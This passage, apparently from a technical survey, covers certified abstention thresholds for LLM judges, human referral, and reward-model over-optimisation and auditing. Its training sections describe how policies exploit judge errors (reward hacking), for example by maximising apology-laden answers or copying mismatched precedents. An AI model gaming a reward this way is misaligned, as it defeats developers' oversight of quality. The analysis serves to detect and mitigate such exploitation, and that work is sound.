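Two numbers measure how well such a rule works. The acceptance rate is the share of cases that the system decides itself. (Many papers call this coverage, but it is different from the coverage of intervals.) The error rate among accepted verdicts is the share of those verdicts that people would disagree with.

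Suppose a judge scores 1,000 cases that people have also labelled.

| Confidence threshold | Accepted | Errors among accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| 0.85 | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| 0.70 | 800 | 70 | 8.75% |
| None | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.70 saves 200 reviews, but 40 of the 200 extra verdicts (20%) are wrong, even though the overall error rate rises only to about 9%. If preventing one wrong verdict justifies ten reviews, the system should decide a case only when the chance of error is below 10%. That justifies lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85, where 8% of the extra verdicts are wrong, but not to 0.70.

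If confidence were perfectly calibrated, a developer who wanted at most 15% errors could accept every verdict with a confidence of 0.85 or more. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested this rule with GPT-4 on comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The rule met the target in 0.1% of 1,000 runs.

### Certifying a threshold

Choosing the threshold by counting errors on labelled cases works better, but luck affects the count. When Jung and colleagues picked the threshold that kept GPT-4's error rate on 500 labelled cases within the target, GPT-4 met the target on new cases in only 54% of runs.

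An exact bound, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, allows for luck. For 95% confidence, it is the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still turn up at least 5% of the time. With no errors in n accepted cases, the bound R follows from

(1 − R)ⁿ = 0.05, so R = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Zero errors in 300 accepted cases therefore gives an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. The bound rises quickly with the number of errors. Five errors in 100 cases give a bound of 10.2%, about twice the observed rate.

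Like marginal coverage, the bound applies only to the overall mix of cases. Suppose only 20 of the error-free cases come from a rare neighbourhood, such as questions about salvage rights. The bound for that neighbourhood alone is 13.9%, and with no labelled cases there it would be 100%. Certifying a bound of 1% there would take 299 error-free cases. Certifying 1% in ten neighbourhoods at once would take 528 in each, because the 5% chance of a mistaken certificate has to be split across all ten.

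A new kind of input therefore can't start with a certified threshold. A developer can send the first cases of that kind to human reviewers while recording what the judge would have decided. If the judge's first 59 confident verdicts all match the reviewers', the error rate for confident verdicts on that kind of input is below 5% with 95% confidence, and the system can start deciding such cases. A run of 59 matches that comes after some mistakes doesn't count, because even a judge with a higher error rate would eventually produce one by chance.

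Trying many thresholds creates a similar problem, since one of them may look good by luck. Jung and colleagues test thresholds in a fixed order, strictest first, and stop when the bound exceeds the target. This procedure can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one passes its test, and at 95% confidence the chance of that is at most 5%.

### Trust or Escalate and SCOPE

A certificate works with any measure of confidence, but a poor measure leaves few cases to accept. Jung and colleagues run the judge five times on each comparison, each time with five examples of one annotator's choices in the prompt. They use the average probability of the winning answer as the confidence. With GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, this method reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.217 to 0.095.

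These examples are precedents of a kind, although nobody chose them for their similarity to the new case. But most of the improvement in calibration seems to come from averaging over varied prompts, not from the human judgments. When Jung and colleagues replaced the labels in the examples with random ones, they still got 85% of the improvement, with an ECE of 0.113. On a set of summaries, they got 75%.

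The full system is a cascade. A cheap model judges first and passes the case to a stronger one if its confidence is low. The system withholds a verdict only if the strongest model's confidence is also low. With a target of 85% agreement with people on Chatbot Arena, the cascade gave a verdict on 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of runs, close to the 90% it was designed for.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a cheaper measure and a looser rule. The judge compares the two answers in both orders, and SCOPE averages the probabilities. A judge that always favours the answer in first place therefore ends up near 50%. For a 10% error target, SCOPE takes the loosest threshold at which the calibration cases satisfy

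0.1 × (accepted cases) − (errors) ≥ 1

With 100 accepted cases, this allows nine errors, while the exact bound at 95% confidence allows four. On the benchmark MT-Bench, SCOPE accepted 25% to 54% of comparisons, depending on the judge, and a version of Trust or Escalate accepted 17% to 23%. That version was at a disadvantage because it counted the five runs' votes instead of averaging their probabilities, which left only three levels of confidence.

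SCOPE's looser rule also has a weaker guarantee. Like the conformal guarantee, it is meant to hold only on average over possible calibration sets. Even the average guarantee has a gap, because the proof treats the new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases, although only the calibration cases set the threshold. Suppose a judge is wrong 12% of the time, however confident it is. There is a 28% chance that its ten most confident calibration verdicts are all correct. SCOPE would then start accepting verdicts, 12% of which would be wrong. The gap mattered little in the main tests, where error rates averaged 9.7% to 9.9%.

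Both guarantees depend on new cases resembling the calibration cases. When Badshah and colleagues calibrated a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge on RewardBench and tested it on Chatbot Arena, its error rate rose from 9.8% to 20.3%. Its acceptance rate barely changed, from 98.2% to 97.7%, so the judge's confidence was almost no help in detecting the problem. Jung and colleagues tested a milder shift, in which all the comparisons came from Chatbot Arena but different chatbots wrote the calibration and test answers. Their cascade still met its target in over 90% of runs.

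### Localize-Then-Decide

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends certified thresholds from pairs to choices among five, ten or 20 responses. The method localises by shortlisting responses to a single prompt. It does not give a local guarantee for a neighbourhood of similar inputs.

1. **Localise.** For each calibration case, the method records how highly the judge ranked the response that people preferred. If the 90th smallest of 99 ranks is 3, the shortlist for every new case is the judge's top three. This is conformal prediction applied to ranks, so the shortlist contains the preferred response at least 90% of the time.
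2. **Decide.** The method scores the shortlisted responses and takes the margin between the best and the second best. It issues a verdict if the margin reaches a threshold and withholds one otherwise. The threshold comes from the exact bound and fixed-order testing, using only calibration cases whose shortlist contains the preferred response.

If each step may fail 10% of the time, accepted verdicts should agree with people at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. This also assumes that a larger margin never makes it more likely that the shortlist missed the preferred response. If the system accepted half the cases and all the misses fell in that half, the miss rate among accepted cases would double to 20%, and the figure would drop to 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. The assumption held in all six settings Li and colleagues checked. In one, the share of misses fell from 9.9% with no threshold to 0.7% with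 a strict one.

The tests used four datasets of pairwise comparisons: TL;DR (summaries), Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and AlpacaEval. Li and colleagues built about 3,000 cases from them for each number of candidates, and counted the response that people had preferred most often as the best. When a prompt had too few responses, they had language models write more by imitating a response that people had not preferred. Nobody compared all the candidates side by side, so it is partly an assumption that people would choose the response counted as best.

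The table gives results for the judge GPT-OSS-120B with ten candidates and a target of 81%. The one-stage method applies a threshold to all ten candidates without a shortlist.

| Dataset | Agreement on all cases | One stage (accepted / agreement) | Two stages (accepted / agreement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 58% | 56% / 85% | 70% / 89% |
| Chatbot Arena | 54% | 50% / 83% | 64% / 88% |
| HH-RLHF | 60% | 58% / 86% | 72% / 90% |
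| AlpacaEval | 57% | 55% / 84% | 69% / 89% |

The two-stage method met the target in 95% to 97% of random splits, and the one-stage method met it in 72% to 79%. With the smaller Llama-3-8B as the judge, the two-stage method accepted 40% to 49% of cases. A cascade of three judges accepted 81% of cases on TL;DR.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of these gains. Li and colleagues explain the one-stage failures by showing that, with many candidates, higher confidence no longer reliably means higher agreement. But fixed-order testing remains valid in that situation, so it should stop early and accept fewer cases rather than miss its target.

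Some of the figures are also inconsistent. One scoring rule uses the margin between the two highest average probabilities. Any shortlist of two or more includes those two responses, so adding a second stage can change the threshold but not the winner or the margin. For Llama-3-8B on TL;DR, the one-stage version accepted 31% of cases with 78% agreement, and the two-stage version accepted 39% with 84%. Per 100 cases, that is 24.2 correct verdicts against 32.8, so eight extra verdicts added 8.6 correct ones. Even if rounding explains the excess, practically every extra verdict would have to be right, although these cases have the smaller margins. The two-stage idea is reasonable, but someone should replicate the results before a developer relies on them.

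### Which signals should trigger a referral

A retrieval-based judge has signals besides its own probability. What each signal can detect depends mostly on how the system computes it.

| Signal | Detects novel cases? | Detects contested cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest precedent | Yes, if the embedding captures what is new | No |
| Disagreement among neighbours | No | Yes, if the neighbours are close |
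| Interval width, basic method | No | No |
| Interval width, quantile regression | Unreliably | Yes |
| Interval width, localised by text distance | Yes, if the new case counts as an infinite error | Partly, where past errors were large |
| Judging model's probability | Unreliably | Yes |
| Judging model's stated confidence | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Jung and colleagues provide the best evidence that a judging model's probabilities can identify cases on which people disagree. They collected three to five human judgments on each of 600 comparisons. On average, 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority when the system gave a verdict, but only 81.5% did when it withheld one. Differences in length and overlap in wording did not explain when it withheld a verdict.

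Stated confidence, the number a model writes when asked how sure it is, was no better than guessing at telling right verdicts from wrong ones in Badshah and colleagues' main tests of four general-purpose judges. Its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.50, compared with 0.69 to 0.82 for averaging probabilities over both orders. These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

ECE alone doesn't show whether a judge's confidence separates its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones. For Llama-3.1-70B on RewardBench, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.059, slightly better than the 0.062 for averaged probabilities, but its AUROC was 0.485, just below chance. Even a judge that gives every verdict the same confidence can have a perfect ECE if that confidence equals its accuracy.

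One sensible rule is to issue a verdict only if a precedent is close, the close precedents mostly agree, and the judging model's probability is high. CaseLaw's rule covers only the first condition, referring a post when no stored case qualifies. If the developer fixes the whole rule in advance, the exact bound applies to the cases the rule accepts. Recording why the system referred a case also helps, because a novel case needs someone who knows the subject, while a contested one needs several raters or a decision about policy.

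### Too many referrals

A strict error target can leave people to decide nearly all the cases. On JudgeBench, a set of hard comparisons in reasoning, maths and coding, SCOPE with a 10% error target accepted the verdict of a 7-billion-parameter judge in only 2% of cases, and that of a 14-billion-parameter judge in 11%.

Mistakes in the calibration labels also increase referrals, because correct verdicts then count as errors. When Badshah and colleagues reversed 10% of the labels, the 32-billion-parameter judge's acceptance rate on RewardBench fell from 98% to 15%. Referring too many verdicts is safer than accepting wrong ones, but avoiding it justifies the expense of careful labeling.

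On questions of fact, a judge can sometimes look for more evidence instead of asking a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) have an unsure judge search the web and judge again, withholding a verdict only if it is still unsure. With a 20% error target, this raised the share of answers that an 8-billion-parameter judge decided from 7% to 82% on one set of factual questions. The share rose less, from 22% to 47%, when a stronger model had written the answers. Searching made judges less certain in 14% to 29% of cases, so extra text doesn't always help. A system could retrieve more precedents in the same way, though this experiment used only web pages.

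### Confident errors

A misleading precedent, such as an approved adult dose retrieved for an answer about a toddler, can make several warning signals fail at once. The precedent is close to the new case, the neighbours may all agree, and the judging model may copy the old label with high confidence. Boundary pairs in the library help because a rejected toddler case makes the neighbours disagree. A developer could also run the judging model with and without the precedents and refer the case to a person if the verdict changes.

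Running more judges may not help. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a report from a company that sells AI predictions of website tests, Dooskin (2026) had a panel of Gemini 3 Flash judges predict which of two page designs had won with real users. On 33 held-out tests where the panel was unanimous, it was right 76% of the time, but always picking the new design would have been right 94% of the time. A separate run made the same choice as the panel on all 31 tests the two runs shared. The sample is small, but the result supports the earlier warning against treating agreement between judges as confidence.

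### When the reviewers are unsure too

A guarantee for accepted verdicts does not cover the cases that people decide. In the example at the start of this section, a threshold of 0.85 leaves 30 errors among 600 accepted verdicts and sends 400 cases to people. If one person reviews each case and disagrees with the majority 18.5% of the time, as annotators did on cases where Jung and colleagues' system withheld a verdict, the reviewers add 74 errors. That is fewer than the judge's 120 errors on the same cases, but most of the remaining errors now come from people.

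Using several reviewers can reduce the effect of one person's mistakes, but reviewers don't always agree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators rated how comprehensive a model's legal reasoning was in cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Their agreement score was 0.09, where 0 means chance-level agreement. Averaging such ratings gives a weak standard for calibrating a judge.

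Agreement among people doesn't prove that they are accurate either. Dooskin also asked 15 experts to predict the results of website tests. The experts agreed with one another fairly well (kappa 0.53), but their predictions were no more accurate than chance. When an answer can be checked, such as whether a piece of code works or a treatment is safe, a test or measurement is better than another opinion.

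A case unlike any in the library may still be routine for the right reviewer. A maritime lawyer can judge an answer about salvage rights that would baffle a crowd worker, so the choice of reviewers can matter more than how many there are. Reviewers also need to be able to say that they can't tell. If they guess instead and the library records the guess as an ordinary precedent, the next similar case will have a close neighbour with a firm label, and the system may decide it without asking anyone.

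## Training a model against the score

The calibration methods described so far measure a judge's errors on answers that nobody selected for their scores. Training a language model against the judge favours the highest-scoring answers, including those the judge overrates.

### How optimisation selects errors

Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a prompt, each with a true value of 5. The judge's errors are random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 16 scores will be about 6.8 on average, which overstates that answer's value by 1.8 points.

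Prediction intervals fail for the same reason. An interval of plus or minus 1.64 around the score contains the true value 90% of the time for a random answer, but only 44% of the time (0.95¹⁶) for the top-scoring of 16 answers, because none of the 16 errors can be above 1.64. Although the answers are all ordinary, the one selected for its score is no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases.

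If the answers differ in quality, part of a high score is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which true values and errors are independent and normally distributed. When the errors average zero, it becomes:

expected true value = average + (score − average) × V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the judge's errors. If the two are equal, an answer that scores 3 points above average has a true value about 1.5 points above average. A developer who knew both variances could then halve each score's distance from the average and get an estimate that isn't inflated, even for the top answer. By this formula, choosing a higher-scoring answer always helps, but by less than the difference in scores.

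Training can do more damage because it also changes the answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy (the language model in training) exploited this until training collapsed. The developer wouldn't have foreseen this from variances measured on ordinary answers, which rarely consist of apologies.

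### Over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The large model's score, which counted as the true reward, rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fit the results:

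- Picking the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true reward, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from where they started. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from picking the best of n samples peaks at 1 point when d = 2 and falls back to zero when d = 4.

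More training data for the reward model reduced the problem. A penalty on KL divergence did no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. The problem also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too.

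*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows how stronger optimisation magnifies a judge's errors. If training finds the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength λ, that policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely, but the judge overrates one by a point. The overrated answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when λ = 1, and 55 times as likely under a weaker penalty of λ = 0.25.

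Ensembles help with some of these errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task, five from each of five pretrained models. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. But on two of the three tasks, reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Ensembles of five reduced over-optimisation, especially when each member had different pretraining, but didn't eliminate it because the members shared some errors. Chat assistants still overused formulaic answer formats, and summaries still became too short when training rewarded factual accuracy.

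Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved a matching result. In an ensemble of n members, the effect of independent errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as n grows, but any bias the members share, such as a mistake copied from a common case library, remains. The researchers ran no ensemble experiments.

### Pessimistic rewards and UARM

A pessimistic reward subtracts a multiple of the judge's uncertainty from its score. Suppose a familiar answer scores 7 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one scores 8 with an uncertainty of 3. With a multiple of 1, the rewards are 6.5 and 5, so training favours the familiar answer. One of the ensemble methods Eisenstein and colleagues tested works this way, using the standard deviation of the members' scores as the uncertainty.

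UARM, the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, gives uncertain scores less influence instead of lowering them. It is designed for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt. GRPO computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. One extreme score can distort the advantages of the whole group. In the paper's example, the policy writes four answers to a prompt requesting a brief, practical tip. A good, short answer scores 8, a long one full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20, and the group average is 9. The good answer's advantage is −0.15 and the long one's is +1.66, so training discourages the good answer and strongly encourages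 the bad one.

UARM tries to prevent this in three steps.

1. **Quantile head.** The reward model predicts a series of quantiles of the human rating instead of one score. Its loss is lopsided. For the 90th percentile, a prediction that is a point too low costs nine times as much as one that is a point too high. The median serves as the score.
2. **Conformal interval.** If the quantiles divide the scale into ten gaps, each gap should contain about 10% of ratings. For each calibration case, UARM counts how many neighbouring gaps it has to join before the shortest such block contains the human rating. It then picks the count that is enough for 90% of calibration cases. A new answer's interval is its own shortest block of that many gaps, so it is wide where the quantiles are spread out.
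3. **Reliability weight.** UARM turns each interval's width into a noise variance, (width / 1.645)². It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores, and treats what is left as the signal variance, S. An answer with noise variance Nᵢ gets

advantage = S / (S + Nᵢ) × (score − group average) / √S

The fraction S / (S + Nᵢ) is close to 1 for a reliable score and close to 0 for a very uncertain one.

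#### What the weight does in the example

Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the answer that scored 20 and 1 for each of the others. The group's variance is about 44 and the average noise variance is about 26, so S is about 18. The bad answer's advantage falls from +1.66 to about +0.40, so training reinforces it much less. But the good answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.22, so training discourages it slightly more.

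The good answer still has a negative advantage because UARM compares every score with the plain group average, which the unreliable score of 20 raises to 9. Applying the same reliability weights to the average would lower it to about 6 and make the good answer's advantage positive.

The conversion from width to noise also looks wrong. A 90% interval for a normal distribution is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, so dividing the full width by 1.645 makes the noise variance four times too large. Overestimating the noise is cautious, but it can waste useful data. If the average noise variance exceeds the group's variance, S is almost zero and the policy learns almost nothing from any of the four answers.

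#### Offline results

The experiments tested whether UARM's uncertainty estimates can identify which of its scores are reliable. The table shows the mean squared error of each method's scores on the half of the test answers for which its uncertainty was lowest.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
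| Basic split conformal | 0.544 | 1.345 | 0.159 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.147 |
| Best other method on each dataset | 0.396 | 0.403 | 0.042 |
| UARM | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

UARM had the lowest error on all three datasets. Its lead over the best alternative was small on HelpSteer (2%) and UltraFeedback (5%) and large on PKU-SafeRLHF (69%), where the scores measure how severe a harm is. These errors depend on both how good a method's scores are and how well it ranks them by uncertainty. Basic split conformal prediction gives every answer an interval of the same width, so it can't rank answers by uncertainty, but it still beat the random half. The results also don't include interval coverage, so they are weak evidence for the abstract's claim of better calibration.

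The abstract also states that UARM reduces reward hacking (exploiting the reward model's errors) and improves the trained model. UARM may well help in training, but the paper reports no reinforcement-learning results, and its limitations section leaves broader online evaluation to future work.

Novel answers are the main concern. UARM's calibration cases come from the same distribution as its training data, and the paper acknowledges that a severe distribution shift during training may make the intervals unreliable. If the quantile head predicts too narrow an interval for an unfamiliar answer, optimisation will select for errors in the width as well as in the score, because the answers with the most influence are those whose scores are too high and whose intervals are too narrow.

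### Weighting the preference data

A developer can also use uncertainty earlier, when fitting the reward model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, argue that a comparison between two unreliable answers is of little use for training, even if the label is right. Their method has a language model answer each prompt several times. An answer counts as more reliable if it comes up often, if it resembles the most common answer, and if the model's answers to that prompt vary little. They use 100 calibration cases per dataset to form conformal sets of answers with 50% and 80% coverage. They then multiply each comparison's training loss by a weight that depends on which sets its two answers belong to.

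Chen and colleagues tested this on three language models and three datasets, with GPT-4o grading the results out of 100. When they used the weights to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, scores were 0.31 to 1.51 points higher than without them. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a reward model, scores were 0.49 to 1.62 points higher. In head-to-head comparisons of summaries, GPT-4o preferred the weighted version to ordinary DPO 56% to 64% of the time.

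The gains are small, but all 18 comparisons favoured the weighted version. The reason the method works is less clear. Chen and colleagues treat the higher-coverage 80% set as more reliable than the 50% set, even though it contains the same answers plus some less typical ones. Typical answers can also be wrong, and some excellent answers are unusual. The results don't show whether the method prevents over-optimisation, because AI models rather than people supplied the preferences and grades, and the weights stay fixed while the policy changes.

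### Precedent-based scores as a reward

Published tests of training against retrieved human judgments are hard to find, so most of what can be said about a nearest-neighbour reward comes from its formula.

The easiest way for a policy to earn a high score is to imitate approved cases. This is fine when the approved answer suits the new prompt. But the policy only has to match an approved case's embedding, so it could copy an approved adult dose into an answer about a toddler, or write a proof that resembles an approved one but has a sign error.

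Training also makes mislabelled precedents much more harmful. Suppose people wrongly approved 1% of the cases in a library, and the policy could steer its answer to a prompt towards any of 200 of them. A randomly chosen case has a 1% chance of being wrong, but there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 is wrong. If a wrongly approved answer is easier to write than a good one, the policy may learn to write it. Basing the score on many neighbours makes this harder, provided they aren't copies of one another.

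A policy can also raise its reward by writing answers that fall in empty regions of the library. The pseudo-case with a label of 0.5 gives an overseer an appropriately uncertain score for these answers, but that score can be higher than the policy would otherwise get. If the policy's usual answers to a hard prompt score 0.3, because people rejected most answers like them, then writing something unlike any precedent raises the reward to about 0.5.

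Changing the pseudo-case's label to 0 makes the reward pessimistic. With the distance scale used earlier (h = 0.2), an answer at distance 0.1 from five approvals scores 0.75, and one at distance 0.9 scores 0.05. But an excellent answer in a new style would also score 0.05 at that distance, so training would suppress it as strongly as nonsense. A developer should keep two numbers, the pessimistic reward for training and an estimate without that pessimism for the overseer, which would be near 0.5 for unfamiliar answers.

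#### A distance penalty in training

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) showed how much the choice of distance matters. They trained a reward model to compress each answer into a representation that keeps what predicts human preferences and drops the rest. During reinforcement learning, they subtracted a penalty from the reward based on how far an answer's representation was from those of answers the policy wrote before that training began.

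They used Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction relative to how much ordinary answers vary in it. If ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 0.1 in one direction and 10 in another, a move of 1 counts as 10 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. This distance clearly separated exploitative answers from normal ones in the compressed representation. Euclidean and cosine distance did not, and outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation weren't reliably exploitative. This may be a problem for case libraries, which usually rely on cosine similarity between general-purpose embeddings.

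Training with the penalty gave better answers, mostly on prompts about harmful requests. With Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred the version trained with the penalty on 39% of Anthropic's harmlessness prompts and the version trained without it on 16%, with ties on the rest. On the helpfulness prompts, the split was 28% to 24%. The penalty also did better than a KL penalty, by 57% to 13% on helpfulness and 30% to 24% on harmlessness, so it seems to leave more room for good new answers. GPT-4 both identified the exploitative answers and judged the results, so a human evaluation would be more convincing. The method also measures distance from the model's own earlier answers, not from cases that people have judged.

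#### The nearest tests of stored examples

*PrivacyAlign*, described earlier, did train language models with a judge that read human annotations, but only annotations for the same tasks.

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward based on similarity to stored answers. The reward was BLEU, an old machine-translation measure that counts short word sequences shared with a reference answer and penalises answers that are too short. On 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, BLEU with five reference answers agreed with people's choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer.

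They then trained three language models with GRPO on 5,000 prompts, using either BLEU or that reward model as the reward. The table shows average scores on four chat benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | Fine-tuned on the references | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

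BLEU is a crude measure, but it comes surprisingly close to a trained reward model. Two annotators compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7B Qwen models, and rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of them. The annotators were co-authors, though they didn't know which model wrote which answer.

The result doesn't carry over directly to a case library. Every training prompt came with its own reference answer, so the method never had to retrieve one from a different prompt, the step that can produce misleading precedents. The references also contained no rejected answers, and a single pass over 5,000 prompts may be too short for over-optimisation to appear. BLEU agreed poorly with the reward models on maths, where correct answers can look very different from each other. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that models trained with a strong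 reward model did better than those trained with BLEU or checklists. The models were developed separately, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

### Labelling fresh outputs

A library of old cases may contain answers that the policy no longer writes. The developer can pause training from time to time, have people judge some of the policy's current answers, and add the judged answers to the library.

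Suppose a policy has learned to write apologetic non-answers, and the closest precedents are five approvals at distance 0.3. With the pseudo-case labeled 0.5, such an answer scores 0.76. If people reject three of these answers, the next one at distance 0.05 from all three scores 0.36, without retraining. The rejections also lower the scores of good answers with similar embeddings, so the developer should add some approved answers from the same region.

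The developer should label the policy's highest-scoring answers, because selection concentrates the judge's errors there. The developer also needs a random sample to estimate how often the judge is wrong overall. Calibration cases need to go through the same selection as the answers the developer will use. If the system always picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers, people should rate the answer it picks for each calibration prompt. The errors then include the 1.8 points from selection, and the intervals are valid for selected answers as long as the policy and the judge don't change. The intervals start to go out of date once training resumes.

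Some evidence suggests that updating the reward model as the policy changes helps. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) alternates between training the policy and refitting the reward model. Each refit gives more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy is more likely to write. This made the reward model more accurate on the policy's current answers, and the final reward was higher than with standard training, which stagnated. The method uses no new labels, so it doesn't test the value of labelling fresh answers. It also can't correct for an exploit that none of the old comparisons resemble, which is where a few new human judgments should help most.

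## Auditing a verdict and correcting the library

New judgments can only fix mistakes that somebody has found. Retrieval should make mistakes easier to find, because the judge can show the precedents behind each verdict. But this helps only if those precedents produced the verdict, and if people who read them notice when the verdict is wrong.

### Recounting a vote

A nearest-neighbour vote counts only the labels of the cases it cites. Suppose 16 neighbours vote 9 to 7 to approve an answer, and an auditor thinks one of the approvals was a mistake. Relabelling that case would tie the vote at 8 to 8, so the majority depended on a single human judgment, which the auditor can look up along with the reason for it. If the vote were 12 to 4, the auditor would have to relabel four cases to reach a tie.

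In a weighted vote, relabelling a case changes the score by that case's share of the total weight. In the earlier example with three neighbours, the closest case had 67% of the weight and was the only approval, so relabelling it would cut the score from 0.67 to zero.

Deleting a case has a different effect from relabelling it, because the 17th nearest case then gets a vote. If the auditor deletes one of the nine approvals and the 17th case is also an approval, the vote is still 9 to 7. Relabelling is the right test when the auditor doubts the judgment, and deletion is right when the case shouldn't be in the library.

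Deleting one case at a time can miss the combined effect of duplicates. If ten copies of a mistaken approval outvote six correct rejections, deleting any one copy still leaves nine approvals, so no single copy appears to affect the verdict. The auditor should also try deleting whole groups, such as every record from one rater or every variation of one seed case.

A recount doesn't check whether the right neighbours were chosen. As *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) points out, a person can't easily check that a cited case really is the nearest without access to the stored cases. An outside auditor therefore needs to be able to search the library. Even then, the embedding doesn't show why two texts are close together. The auditor can get some idea by changing one detail of the new case and searching again. If changing "toddler" to "adult" returns the same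 16 neighbours, the patient's age isn't affecting the search.

### Finding bad cases with Shapley values

Recounts work for a single disputed verdict. To find bad cases across a whole library, a developer can use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. If cases are added to an empty library one at a time, each may improve or worsen the vote on a test case with a known label. A case's Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders of adding the cases.

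For most models this takes far too much computing, because every step means training a new model. For an unweighted vote, *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) found an exact shortcut. Sort the N cases from nearest to farthest, and let mᵢ be 1 if case i has the same label as the test case and 0 if it doesn't. If N is at least k, then:

- value of the farthest case = m_N / N
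- value of case i = value of case i+1 + ((mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁) / k) × (min(k, i) / i)

Here is the result for a library of four cases with k = 2.

| Case, nearest first | Label matches the test case | Has a vote | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | −1/6 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 1/3 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 1/3 |
| 4 | No | No | 0 |

The values add up to 1/2, the share of votes that were right. Case 1 has a negative value because it takes a vote away from a better case. Case 3 gets as much credit as case 2 without having voted, because it would vote if a closer case were missing. Shapley values therefore measure how useful a case is to the library, and a recount better explains a single verdict.

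Averaging each example's value over many test cases and ranking the examples from lowest to highest gives the developer a list with the most suspect examples first. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, corrected a flaw in the original method, which counts unfilled neighbour places as wrong votes when the library is very small. Their version found mislabelled data better on most of the datasets they tried.

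A person should review the suspect cases before anyone deletes them, because a correct case can also have a low value. The two cases in a boundary pair, such as the earlier ones about users aged 17 and 19, each vote the wrong way on questions just across the boundary, so automatic deletion could remove both.

Until recently, there was no practical way to compute exact Shapley values for weighted votes when the score is a weighted average. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (Lyu and Peng, 2026) provides a method that takes 8.5 seconds per test case with 100,000 stored cases and k = 5. The usual alternative is to sample random orders, which works poorly for large libraries. Given the same computing time and ten test cases, agreement between the sampled and exact rankings fell from 0.93 with 150 stored cases to 0.34 with 100,000, where 1 means an identical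 order and 0 means no relation.

### Tracing a trained head's score

A linear reward head can be traced back to its training data too. If training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty of (λ/2) × |θ|² on the weights, then at the minimum

lead of A over B = (1/λ) × sum over comparisons of (1 − pᵢ) × dᵢᵀ(z_A − z_B)

Here dᵢ is the embedding of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and pᵢ is the probability the head gives to the correct choice. A training comparison counts for more if pᵢ is low and if its two answers differ in the same way as A and B.

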